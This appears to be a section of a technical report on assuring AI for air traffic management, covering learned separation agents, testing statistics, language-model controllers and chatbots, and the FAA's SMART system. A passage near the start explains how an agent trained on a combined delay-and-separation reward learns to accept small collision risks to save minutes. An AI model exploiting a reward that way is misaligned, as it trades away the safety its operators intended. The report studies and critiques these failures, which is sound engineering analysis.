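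Carvell and colleagues find similar simplifications in earlier research. Brittain and Wei let their agent change only speeds, kept all aircraft at one level and used a three-mile separation minimum. Vouros and colleagues allowed turns, climbs and speed changes among many aircraft, but penalised only losses of separation. That reward does not discourage an agent from a risky climb through another aircraft's level if such climbs usually keep the aircraft separated.

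### Penalties, constraints and filters

A reward that combines delay and separation allows an agent to trade safety for less delay. Suppose the reward deducts one point for each minute of delay and 10,000 points for a loss of separation. A shortcut that saves three minutes with a one in 10,000 chance of a loss of separation gains three points and loses an average of one, so a well-trained agent takes it. If a busy sector offers 1,000 such shortcuts a day, it will have a loss of separation about every ten days. In general, the agent takes a shortcut whenever the probability of a loss of separation is less than the minutes saved divided by the penalty. A larger penalty lowers that limit but does not remove it, and can make the agent give unnecessary instructions to avoid remote risks.

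A hard constraint instead limits the agent to instructions that keep aircraft five miles or 1,000 feet apart. The agent minimises delay within that set, so it cannot give up separation to reduce delay. The exam results show the effect on a less critical goal. Falcon's developers made the agreed exit conditions a constraint, and Falcon scored perfectly on coordination, while Hawk missed three exit levels in its first attempt.

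A filter can add a hard constraint to an agent that learned from a reward. It might work like this:

1. The agent ranks its possible instructions.
2. The filter simulates the first one with slow and fast climbs, changes of wind and a late response from the pilot, and assumes that no further instructions follow.
3. If separation falls below the minimum in any of these cases, the filter blocks the instruction and tries the next.
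4. The first to pass goes to the aircraft. If none passes, a controller or a simpler fallback has to take over.

The assumption of no further instructions, which is also the college's standard, keeps the filter from running out of safe options. If the last approved instructions keep all aircraft separated without further instructions, doing nothing remains safe at the next step. This holds only as far ahead as the filter checks, and only if it has allowed for aircraft about to enter the sector.

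Mallard, another Bluebird agent, includes a similar check in its planning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for airspace where aircraft follow fixed lanes. The left and right lanes of a route are seven miles apart, so aircraft in different lanes stay separated sideways without instructions. Mallard picks a standard solution to each conflict, such as moving both aircraft to their left-hand lanes, and simulates the whole sector to check whether this causes another conflict. The simulation runs up to an hour ahead and includes a case in which radio contact fails for 15 minutes. So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios.

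Computing time may again be a problem. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so simulating one hour would take 72 seconds. Mallard is supposed to repeat its cycle every few seconds, simulating several candidates in several scenarios each. Running the simulations in parallel would help, but each would still have to be much faster, which may make it less accurate.

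The filter also depends on the simulator. If the twin overestimates how fast some aircraft climb, Mallard will approve an unsafe climb, and a test in the same twin will show the climb as safe. Similarly, the two British flight-plan computers failed together because they ran the same software. A filter that uses simple worst-case limits on speed and climb rate would depend less on the simulator and be easier to assure by conventional methods, but it would block some safe instructions.

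### How much failure-free testing can prove

The agents' record of no lost separation is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
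- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

The same rule works for hours of operation. Three half-hour exercises make 1.5 hours, so completing them without a loss of separation rules out only rates above two losses per hour. To show a rate below one in 10 million hours, an agent needs about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take fifteen sectors running day and night more than 200 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. If the developers then change the agent, they have to start again.

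Simulating thirty million hours of traffic would take only 25 days on 1,000 computers running at 50 times real speed. But the hours must be independent and resemble real traffic. Thirty million hours of small variations on 31 training exercises would provide a lot of evidence about performance on those exercises, but little about a crossing that none of them contains.

Counting less serious events gives results sooner. The assessor found seven safety lapses by Hawk in an hour and a half, enough to show a problem even though no aircraft had lost separation. If a later version made no such lapse in 300 hours, that would put an upper limit of one in 100 hours on the lapse rate. A safety case would also need evidence of how often a lapse leads to a loss of separation, and how often a loss of separation leads to a collision.

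### Simulating rare events

Rare-event simulation concentrates computing time on the cases most likely to go wrong. One method, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions artificially common and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose an agent loses separation only when a pilot misses a call and the aircraft also climbs unusually slowly, each with a probability of one in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million flights, so ordinary simulation would need 100 million flights to produce about 100 losses of separation. If engineers raise each probability to one in ten, 10,000 flights produce about as many. Each condition is now 100 times too common, so the engineers count each loss as 1/10,000 of a loss, and the estimate is still one in a million.

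Another method, called splitting, approaches the event in stages. The engineers save every run in which two aircraft come within, say, ten miles of each other, restart many copies from that point with new random winds and delays, save those that come within nine miles, and so on. If one run in ten at each stage reaches the next, the probability of getting through six stages is one in a million, but no stage needs more than a few thousand runs.

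Both methods estimate the probability in the simulator, which may differ from the real probability. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not reduce this difference. In the first example, icing might both slow the climb and distract the crew. If one in ten of the pilots who miss a call is also climbing slowly, the real probability is one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate.

This is a serious limit for the twin, because its distribution of descent times differs from the real one by up to 16 percentage points and may be no more accurate for the one flight in 100,000 that matters here. Events such as radio failure and cabin decompression occur in the twin only when somebody sets them up by hand, so it has no realistic frequencies for them. For now, rare-event methods are therefore better suited to finding an agent's weaknesses and comparing two versions of it than to proving an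 accident rate.

### Shadow trials beside live traffic

A shadow trial would test both the agent and the twin against current traffic. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that NATS planned one for 2026. Live data would flow one way from the control centre into the twin, where an agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft while human controllers handled the real ones. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace from 20,000 to 30,000 feet over London while controllers worked the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

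In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still listed the shadow trial as an aim and the live data connection as under development. Neither NATS nor its partners appear to have published any results by early December. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) still described Bluebird as a research partnership exploring how AI could support air traffic management.

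Even a successful trial would be hard to interpret. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller leaves alone, the simulated flight diverges from the real one, and nobody can observe how the real aircraft would have responded. The researchers could reset the digital twin to the real positions after each instruction, but they would then be testing single decisions instead of the agent's handling of a whole sector. A year of continuous testing in one sector without a failure would also only establish an upper bound of about one failure per 2,900 hours.

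The trial could be more useful for testing the twin, because researchers can check its predictions against every real flight, at least for the instructions that human controllers give. The partners have also released an open-source version, Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, so other researchers can now examine part of the twin and use it to train and compare their own agents. NATS also uses the technology for a less critical task, assessing people who apply to become controllers.

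## Language models for traffic managers and controllers

Project Bluebird's agents send their instructions as data in a fixed format, whereas a language model can take requests and answer them in ordinary English. This is convenient for traffic managers and controllers, who communicate by written advisories, phone calls and radio. Researchers have tried language models on two tasks with very different risks. One is looking up how traffic managers dealt with past delays, and the other is telling simulated aircraft how to avoid each other.

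### ChatATC and the archive of past delays

Traffic managers at the FAA's command centre repeatedly write ground delay programmes for familiar problems, such as wind in New York or fog in San Francisco. Button reports that Wayne Hubbard, an FAA traffic management officer, mentioned this chore to Max Li, an engineer at the University of Michigan. Li, Hubbard and others then built ChatATC, a chatbot that retrieves and summarises past programmes.

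For *CHATATC*, Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 86,842 advisories for 146 airports, issued between February 2000 and November 2023. The total includes proposals, revisions and cancellations, so the number of separate programmes is smaller. The researchers did not give most of these advisories to the chatbot. In one test they pasted the 13 longest into a prompt for GPT-4. In another they used a university tool to adapt GPT-4 to the 500 longest advisories from a single airport, once for San Francisco and once for Newark.

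| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me about the Newark programme | A wind programme from November 2022, with its hourly rates, an average delay of 44 minutes and a maximum of 105 | Accurate, according to the researchers |
| Give an example of a programme due to weather | A San Francisco programme for low cloud, with an average delay of 35.8 minutes | Relevant |
| Which San Francisco programme had the highest maximum delay? | One from February 2009, with 784 minutes | Wrong: the highest was 1,444 minutes |

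Even the first answer needs checking, because as printed it lists nine hourly rates for a ten-hour programme. The advisory itself may have been missing a rate, but a manager who wanted to reuse the rates would have to open the advisory to find out.

An ordinary database query finds the largest of 86,842 numbers at once. ChatATC's answer quoted one advisory, which suggests that it found a text mentioning a long delay without comparing it with the others. The advisory with the 1,444-minute delay may not have been among its 500. Abdulhak and colleagues point out that managers seldom ask for extremes, and that ChatATC answered questions about rates and causes correctly. They also prompted it to list the date, times, rate, runways and cause of each programme as bullet points. The answers became tidier, but from then on ChatATC could not retrieve exact dates, although the advisories contain them.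 The paper gives no accuracy rate for any kind of question, so a manager cannot learn from it how often to expect a wrong answer.

The researchers advise against using ChatATC for anything safety-critical, for predicting traffic or for working out the best response to a problem. They also worry that managers might come to rely on it too much. They call strategic flow management "non-safety critical", which is fair if managers use the chatbot only as a memory aid, but not if one copies a wrong landing rate from a summary into a new programme.

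Li told Button that users should not rely on the current version of ChatATC for decisions. The team has built a phone app and said research with traffic managers could begin in 2026. Li would eventually like ChatATC to suggest three or four ideas, of which perhaps half would be useful. Michael McCormick, a former vice president in the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, sees little promise in this because ground delay programmes are already fairly easy to analyse and write.

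McCormick is more positive about a second tool from the same team, which invents disruptions for training traffic managers. Li estimates that a person needs 15 to 20 hours to write one such script. Statistical models first generate realistic figures for weather and delays, and the language model then writes a story around them. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses language models to write traffic scenarios for training controllers. Both tools are meant to invent scenarios, and an instructor can reject an implausible one before any trainee sees it.

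### Separating aircraft in a simulator

A language model can also act as an agent, which means that it calls other programs and reacts to their results. Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, connected models to BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent works in a loop:

1. It asks the simulator for the position, height and speed of every aircraft.
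2. It asks which pairs are in conflict and how much time is left.
3. It chooses an instruction, such as a descent of 2,000 feet, and sends it.
4. It checks the traffic again and continues until no conflict remains.

Some tests used a single model, while others split the work among a planner, an executor that turned the plan into commands, and a verifier that looked for remaining conflicts. The researchers also tried adding a library of solutions to earlier conflicts. The test set had 120 conflicts between two, three or four aircraft, all of which would have ended in a collision if nobody intervened.

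| Conflicts solved out of 120 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 112 | 62 |
| One agent with library | 119 | 91 |
| Three agents | 116 | 115 |
| Three agents with library | 116 | 115 |

The best score, 119, probably overstates the agent's ability. The library held 110 documents "out of a possible 120", so it seems to have been built from the same 120 conflicts used in the test, and the agent could look up a solution to the problem it was solving. The score without the library, 112 (93%), is a fairer measure. Four of the eight failures in that run were collisions.

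Andriuškevičius and Sun then improved the prompts and reran the conflicts that the agents had failed to solve. In four of the six setups they retried, the agents now solved all of these conflicts. But the researchers did not rerun the conflicts already solved, and the agents might have failed on some of those with the new prompts. The agents might also have solved some of the failed conflicts on a second attempt with the old prompts, because the models' output is partly random.

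These agents are attractive partly because they explain their decisions, but the explanations can be false. In one failed case, Llama sent two aircraft to 15,500 and 16,000 feet and explained that the 500 feet between them was more than the required 2,000. Andriuškevičius and Sun blame the limits of that model, but a plan they print from a failed GPT-4o run contains a similar mistake. The plan states that all aircraft will be at least 2,000 feet apart, but it puts them at 25,000, 26,200, 27,800 and 30,000 feet, so two of the gaps are only 1,200 and 1,600 feet. Those gaps would be legal in most cruising airspace, but subtracting the altitudes shows that the explanation is false.

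Speed was also a problem, since a prompt for four aircraft could take more than ten minutes to process on a university computing cluster. A commercial service read input thousands of times faster, so the delay depends on the hardware, but a controller's tool would need a guaranteed response time.

### Smaller models with extra training

Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, report work at NASA's Ames Research Center with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it by trial and error to steer one aircraft past five others. Each prompt described the traffic in words and numbers, and the model had to pick one of five changes of heading. Over 1,000 simulated flights, these shares reached the destination without a collision:

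| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 65.9% | 94.8% |
| Small neural network | 64.3% | 96.1% |

The paper's abstract gives 96.1% as the language agent's score, but the results table shows that this score belongs to the small network. The two scores differ by 13 flights in 1,000, which could be chance. The network earned a clearly better average reward because it made fewer unnecessary turns, and it has about 12,000 trainable parameters, compared with more than seven million for GPT-2. Untrained models, which steer more or less at random, succeed about two-thirds of the time, so the scores look more impressive than they are. Xue and colleagues say they were not trying to outperform traditional methods. Their results give no reason to prefer a language model to the small network for a task this narrow, and the small network is also easier to test.

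In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained the language model Qwen-Math-7B to tell delivery drones to accelerate, decelerate or hold their speed, using answers from a program of if–then rules as the correct ones. Training raised the share of the model's answers that matched the program's from 27% to 88%. In simulations with 25 to 30 drones, ten of them steered by the model, the share that finished without a near-collision rose from 5–20% to 52–77%, depending on the scenario.

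If a drone had to get five critical decisions right, with an 88% chance of getting each one right and independent errors, it would succeed 53% of the time. Each scenario had only ten runs, and the results varied widely. The largest gap in the study is that it doesn't report how the rule program would have done if it had steered all the drones itself, a comparison Sharifi and colleagues leave for future work. This matters because the model was trained to imitate those rules, which are faster, repeatable and readable line by line.

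All these scores are for particular models and test sets. Stronger models would probably do better, but a developer would still need evidence for the model it wanted to use.

### The same conflict fifty times

Few of these studies repeat a test often enough to show how much the outcome varies. Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues (2024) did so in *ChatATC*, a conference abstract. They set up two aircraft at 25,000 feet, flying at the same speed towards the same point, and ran the conflict 50 times for each kind of instruction. The chatbot kept the aircraft apart in 30 runs when it could change only headings, in 33 when it could change only speeds and in all 50 when it could change only altitudes. The researchers suggest that altitude is easiest because a simple subtraction confirms the separation, whereas a turn requires reasoning about space and time together.

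Even 50 successes out of 50 rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and only for this one conflict. The 60% score for headings depends on randomness in the agent's output. If the researchers had removed that randomness, the agent would have given the same instruction every time and scored either 0% or 100%. Neither score would have shown what happens when one aircraft is two miles further away.

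*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a larger test set in the cockpit, gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks each and ran every task three times. In 30.6% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Two models had nearly the same overall success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%, but completed 50.7% and 42.5% of the tasks respectively in all three runs, a difference that a buyer who sees only the overall rate would miss. Both models would have completed only about 21% of the tasks in all three runs if their successes had been spread at random across tasks, so each model mostly succeeds on the same tasks. For most of the models, more than half of the steps left out of a failed run appeared in another run of the same task, so a successful demonstration is poor evidence that a model will include a step next time.

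### Fabricated output

A language model chooses each token according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. Unless someone adds a check, radio frequencies in its answer are not compared with a list of real ones, so it can produce a frequency that is plausible but invented. Such errors are often called hallucinations.

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, act as the controller for a light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay. They fed in the pilot's real transmissions one at a time and compared the models' replies with what the controllers had said. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. On average the models scored about 4.1 for using callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction.

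A human expert regraded 180 replies and gave them 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, so the two sets are not independent, but correctness was the lowest-scoring criterion in both. The selection favoured the models, because GPT-5.5 graded only the replies that most resembled the real ones. However, the models were at a disadvantage because they had no radar picture or current weather, and no controller could do the job without those. The study is therefore better evidence of what models do when information is missing than of how well they could control traffic if they had it.

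The models often made up information. In some runs the researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the real controllers' words, to stop its mistakes from accumulating. The real transmissions included wind and pressure readings. The models imitated these readings but invented the values, and their average score for avoiding fabrication fell from 2.9 to 2.4. An invented pressure setting is dangerous because it makes the altimeter show the wrong height.

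Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. After a pilot reviewed early outputs, the researchers turned the mistakes into a list of prohibitions in the prompt. With the longest version of this prompt, models tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot in the conversation needed an instruction. Each such reply became part of the conversation and made another "Roger" more likely. One model failed to hand the aircraft over to the next control tower, but did it correctly when given the real conversation up to that point.

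A safer design uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to supply factual values. The model can write "wind" and leave a gap, and the code can fill in the latest reading or block the message if there is none. For summaries, code can check that every number appears in the advisory the model cites. This would catch an invented rate, but it would miss ChatATC's answer of 784 minutes if that figure is in the advisory it quoted, because only the claim that it was the highest would be false. Critics of the FAA's SMART system have also raised concerns about fabricated output.

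### An optimiser, a predictor and a language model compared

The table compares a solver that assigns ground delay, a learned model that predicts an aircraft's time to the runway, and a general language model that answers requests in text.

| | Optimiser | Narrow predictor | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input space** | Flights, limits and costs in a fixed format | A fixed list of values, such as wind and aircraft type | Almost any text, including vague or contradictory requests |
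| **Stated objective** | A formula, such as least total delay | A formula used in training, such as least average error | Formulas used in training; the task itself is usually described only in words |
| **Hard constraints** | Enforced if written as constraints, but not if only penalised | Usually added after the model has run | A prompt cannot enforce them; separate code can |
| **Repeatability** | Good with fixed software and settings, but ties and time limits can change the plan | Good, apart from rounding | Random by default; fixed settings help, but rounding can still change a word |
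| **Proof of quality** | Feasibility check and lower bound | Error rates on new data; proofs of some properties for small networks | Success rates on sample tasks |
| **Typical failure** | The best answer to a wrongly stated problem, or no good answer in time | A plausible but wrong number in unusual conditions | A fluent false statement, an omission or a misread request |
| **Feasibility of testing** | A separate program can check every plan | Large tests within a stated range, with few rare cases | A small sample of possible requests, unless the task is narrow |
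| **Effect of a supplier's update** | May return a different plan of equal cost; the checker still works | New parameters need new tests | May change answers on any task, even with the same prompt |

Randomness is a poor way to tell the three apart. A language model is repeatable, or nearly so, if it always picks the most likely token. The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer that handles several requests at once may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from different text. Solvers can also return different plans with the same objective value.

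Like language models, prediction models and solvers can give wrong answers that look reliable. A time-to-runway model can be 40 seconds out for a rare aircraft type and display that prediction in the same way as an accurate one. A solver can prove that a plan is optimal when it was given the wrong landing rate.

The important differences are how precisely someone can define a correct answer and how easily a program can check it. The definition of a correct delay plan fits on one page. A predicted landing time can be checked once the aircraft lands. A program can check the numbers in a summary of the day's restrictions, but a person has to judge whether the summary leaves out something important, and that may take as long as writing it.

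These properties depend on the task as much as on the type of model. The NASA researchers restricted GPT-2 to five headings and prompts with a fixed layout, which made it in practice a narrow predictor that they could test on 1,000 flights. A developer can therefore make a language model much easier to assure by narrowing its task.

Updates need particular care when the model runs on a supplier's computers, because the supplier may retire a version or change the instructions and filters around it without any action by the air navigation provider. The provider can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and keep a set of test requests to run before each switch. It can also run an open model on its own machines, as the NASA study did for translating commands. The provider then decides when to update, but it has to maintain the system itself and may have to accept a weaker model.

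### The six flights again

In the small scheduling example, flights A, B, C and D are due in period 1, E in period 2 and F in period 3, and the airport can land two flights per period. Suppose a manager asks a language model for a schedule, and its confidently worded output lands A and B in period 1, C, D and E in period 2, and F in period 3, for a total delay of only two periods.

A checker counts three flights in period 2 and rejects the plan. The promised total is also impossible, because every valid schedule has at least three periods of delay. Other mistakes need other checks:

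| Plan (periods 1 / 2 / 3) | Capacity check | Flight-list check | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B / C, D, E / F | Fails | Passes | Three flights in period 2 |
| A, B / C, E / F | Passes | Fails | D is missing |
| A, B / C, E / F, G | Passes | Fails | D is missing and G doesn't exist |
| A, B / C, D / E, F, with fog cutting period 2 to one landing | Passes | Passes | The stated capacity is wrong |

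A checker that tests only the capacity limit accepts the second plan, and leaving out a flight makes that limit easier to meet. Counting the flights reveals the error in the second plan but not in the third, which has six flights like the original list. The checker has to match every flight by name against a list that did not pass through the language model.

No check of the schedule can detect the wrong capacity in the last row, because detecting it requires a better forecast or a report from the airport that it is landing fewer aircraft than expected.

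A program can ask the language model for another plan when the checker rejects one, but repeated attempts can hide a poor model. Suppose each attempt is wrong half the time and the checker catches 95% of the wrong plans. Out of 100 attempts, 50 correct plans and 2.5 wrong ones get through, so almost 5% of the accepted plans are wrong, however many attempts each one takes. If the model is wrong only 10% of the time, the share falls to about 0.6%. A provider should therefore record how often the checker rejects plans, and switch to rationing by schedule after a set number of failures.

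There is little reason to let a language model build the schedule, whether for six flights or six hundred. Rationing by schedule is quicker, and a solver can also give a lower bound. A language model is more useful for finding out what the traffic manager wants.

### Letting a solver decide

*I Want It That Way* (2023) argues for combining the two. A solver needs every preference and constraint in a structured form before it starts, but people often don't know what they want until they see a possible answer. A traffic manager might look at the even plan, notice that E is a period late and only then remember its connecting passengers. The manager could type this in plain English, and a language model would turn it into a constraint for the solver.

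*LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) shows two ways a language model can fail when a vehicle has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. When the model planned the path itself, the vehicle failed to avoid the obstacles. When the model only translated the task for a formal planning tool, the tool found a safe path if the translation was correct, but a wrong translation led to a wrong path. Adding a second language model to check the translation improved the success rate, but the researchers acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee.

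A second model is a weak check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In the Delft experiments, adding a verifier helped Llama greatly. With GPT-4o, the team of three agents and the single agent each had four collisions, although the team avoided the less serious losses of separation.

In the six-flight example, the manager says that E must land on time. A correct translation of this request forces E into period 2, and the solver can return the uneven plan, with D two periods late. If the language model applies the request to F instead, the solver returns the even plan, because F is already on time in that plan. The solver proves the plan optimal for the mistranslated request, and the checker confirms that all six flights have slots within capacity, but E is still late.

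Xue and colleagues also tested models that turn plain English into simulator commands. Using one model to choose the command and another to fill in the values worked best, and was right 71% of the time, against 43% for a single model. These were small models, and larger ones might do much better. But checking that a command is correctly formed would not catch one that sends the wrong aircraft to 27,000 feet.

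Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so that the controller can catch misunderstandings, and a translation tool can use a similar check. Ordinary code, without a language model, would turn the structured constraint back into a standard sentence such as "Flight F must land by period 3", and the manager would confirm or reject it. If 29% of translations are wrong and the manager overlooks one wrong sentence in 20, about one request in 70 still reaches the solver mistranslated. The manager might also overlook a larger share of errors as the translator improves, because errors would be rarer.

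Restricting what the language model can change gives better protection. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) describes such a restriction for drones. A language model translates the user's request into formal constraints, and an integer programme searches for a route that meets them. If none exists, the solver identifies a small set of constraints that cannot all be met. The language model may then choose whether to relax a condition or its timing, and the solver calculates the smallest change needed. Obstacles and no-fly zones are never among the options, so a misunderstanding at this stage cannot remove them.

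The same division would suit ground delay. If a manager asks for C, D and E all to land in period 2, the solver finds that the request exceeds the limit of two landings. The language model could help choose which flight to move, but it could not raise the limit. The flight list and landing rates would go directly from the operational database to the solver and the checker. If the language model copied the rate instead, and wrote two landings where the manager had said one, a checker that read the limit from the same translation would accept a plan with two landings.

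The German Aerospace Center (DLR) applies a related idea to controllers. *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)* (Berro, Stefani and Christensen, 2026) presents a prototype in which a conventional tool finds ways to resolve a future conflict and a language model helps pick the one closest to the controller's instructions. If every option keeps the aircraft separated, a misread instruction causes an unwanted turn or climb, but not a conflict. The safety case then rests mainly on the tool that generates the options, which engineers can test without the language model.

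Reproducing an incident would still require the exact model and settings. The prototype's setup guide, DLR-KI's *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface*, includes tests for repeatable output, both with a fixed random seed and with the model always choosing the most likely token. It says that these tests will probably fail on some installations, but that this matters only to users who need reproducible results. That is reasonable for a research demonstration, but an incident investigator would need reproducible results. An operational version should therefore store each request, its translation, the options and the final choice, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision even if the model later gives a different answer.

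EASA offers little specific guidance yet on the safety argument, but it would be simplest to make for a tool that managers can do without. If the translator fails or repeatedly mistranslates a request, the manager should be able to enter the same constraint in an ordinary form, with fields for the flight and its latest landing time.

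## The SMART flow-management system in the United States

The FAA uses an AI system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) to advise traffic managers across the United States. SMART predicts congestion and helps specialists recommend new routes and departure times. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November. Three days later a communications failure halted departures nationwide. Some people suspected SMART, but the evidence points to a fault in the telecommunications network. It is much harder to judge, from what the FAA has published, whether it tested SMART well enough before relying on it.

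### From 200 data streams to a local decision

In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence, a software startup, a contract for two connected products, according to the agency's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The first, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), will become the main platform of the command centre that issues ground delay programmes. It estimates traffic and capacity from flight plans, airline schedules and live positions. The second, SMART, is an enhancement within FMDS that uses these data to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. FedScoop puts the contract at nearly $876 million over 12 years. This figure covers both products, although some reports give it as the price of SMART alone.

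SMART went into use 91 days after the FAA announced the contract, although work had started earlier. CAPA's *FAA hoping to test SMART system in Sep-2026* (2026) reported in June that the FAA was developing it with Thales, Palantir and Air Space Intelligence. Phillip Buckendorf, Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, calls the technology "commercially proven" and says that major airlines already use it. But success at airlines is only partial evidence that it will work for the FAA, because an airline plans only its own flights and the FAA has to fit everyone's flights into limited airspace.

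SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). With so many inputs, gaps will be common. If each stream works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all 200 will be working only 82% of the time. The FAA therefore needs a rule for what SMART should do when, for example, one centre's staffing figures are several hours old.

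Ryan and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*, give matching accounts of how a recommendation reaches the people who act on it:

1. SMART forecasts traffic and shows where demand may exceed capacity.
2. FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. The command centre passes them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
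4. Local managers decide whether to act on them.
5. Controllers keep the resulting traffic separated, as they did before.

Suppose SMART predicts 24 flights in a sector that can handle 18. The specialists might recommend routing six of them around the sector, or holding them at the gate until it is less busy. This is the same kind of problem as assigning ground delay, but the FAA wants to solve it much earlier. Daleo reported in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials hoped to predict conditions up to six months ahead. The first demonstration was to focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

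### Planning traffic and separating aircraft

SMART does not tell aircraft how to avoid each other. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for separation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers the traffic near airports and en route, according to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, made SMART sound like a system that directs aircraft when he called it "an unproven AI air traffic control system" on launch day and said that it "holds Americans' lives in its hands" (*Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026).

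The FAA's publicity probably added to the confusion. The agency announced the launch under the title *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, and its fact sheet says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". To a controller, a conflict means two aircraft on course to come too close. The FAA seems to mean plans that clash, such as too many flights due in one place at the same time. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford has told senators that SMART would deal with "conflicting flight plans and scheduling practices" before departure, which supports this reading. Some reports also say that the recommendations go to controllers, but the more detailed accounts say they go to local managers.

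Planning can still affect safety, because an accepted recommendation changes how many aircraft a controller has to handle. In EUROCONTROL's severity scheme, a heavier workload alone is a class 4 effect, much less severe than a missed conflict.

SMART's handling of storms may carry more risk than the rest of its work. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), the FAA currently blocks off bad weather with large rectangles, although storms often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. The agency wants SMART to help find these gaps. If a gap is 20 nautical miles wide and one side is closing at 30 knots, it will be gone in 40 minutes, so a flight due there in 90 minutes cannot use it. If the forecast misses this, the pilots will see the storm on their own radar and ask for a way around it. Several crews may ask at about the same time, and controllers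 then have to fit them into airspace that may already be full. The rectangles waste airspace but leave a margin for forecasting errors. Like the learned markers for final approach, SMART would gain capacity by reducing a margin, which is safe only if its forecasts are good enough to compensate.

### Algorithms and the fear of hallucinations

The FAA's fact sheet introduces SMART's predictions with the words "Using AI" but does not name a method. The June press release mentions "predictive modeling" in FMDS, and Bedford has said that the aim is to "strategically optimize and balance" demand. These descriptions would fit a learned model that predicts traffic and a solver that spreads it out, but they would also fit other designs. They don't show whether SMART includes a language model. In October, lawmakers asked the FAA which AI models SMART uses and how the agency had validated their accuracy.

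House Democrats also feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to an audit request quoted by ABC News. People mostly use "hallucinate" to describe language models. If SMART uses a language model to write recommendations or summarise weather reports, the model could invent a runway closure or a landing rate, unless ordinary code supplies those values from a database.

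Without a language model, SMART would not fabricate text, but it could still mislead the specialists. A predictor might forecast a gap in a storm that closes before aircraft reach it. A solver might produce an optimal plan for a centre with twelve controllers when only nine are on duty. These errors would look much like an invented value to the manager who receives the recommendation.

It is therefore reasonable to ask whether SMART hallucinates, but the claim that it does is unsupported. An assurance from the FAA that SMART contains no language model would rule out only one source of error. It would be more useful to know what share of its recommendations rested on wrong information, and how many of those somebody caught. These figures would be meaningful for any type of AI, although the tests needed to produce them would differ.

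### What reviewers can catch

The specialists, the command centre and the local managers must all approve a recommendation before it affects traffic. If each group overlooks one bad recommendation in five, and their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of bad recommendations get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

But the three groups may all be looking at the same forecast. Suppose that 30 of every 100 bad recommendations result from data errors that none of the groups can detect from the information they have. All 30 get through, along with about one in 125 of the other 70, so almost 31% get through. This is nearly 40 times as many as before, and adding a fourth group with the same information would hardly help.

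Local managers are probably the most useful reviewers because they know things that may be missing from the platform's data, such as that two controllers have just gone home ill. To apply this knowledge, they need to understand which data SMART already uses. This is a practical reason to train them before the system goes into use.

People also tend to rely too much on automated advice, particularly when they are overworked. Lawmakers make this point in their letter of 9 October, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), citing a 2010 review of research by Parasuraman and Manzey, and add that the FAA is already short of controllers. A manager who relies too much on SMART might accept a bad recommendation without much thought, or might fail to notice a coming overload because SMART has not flagged it. Reviewing recommendations does not protect against the second error, because there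 is no recommendation to review.

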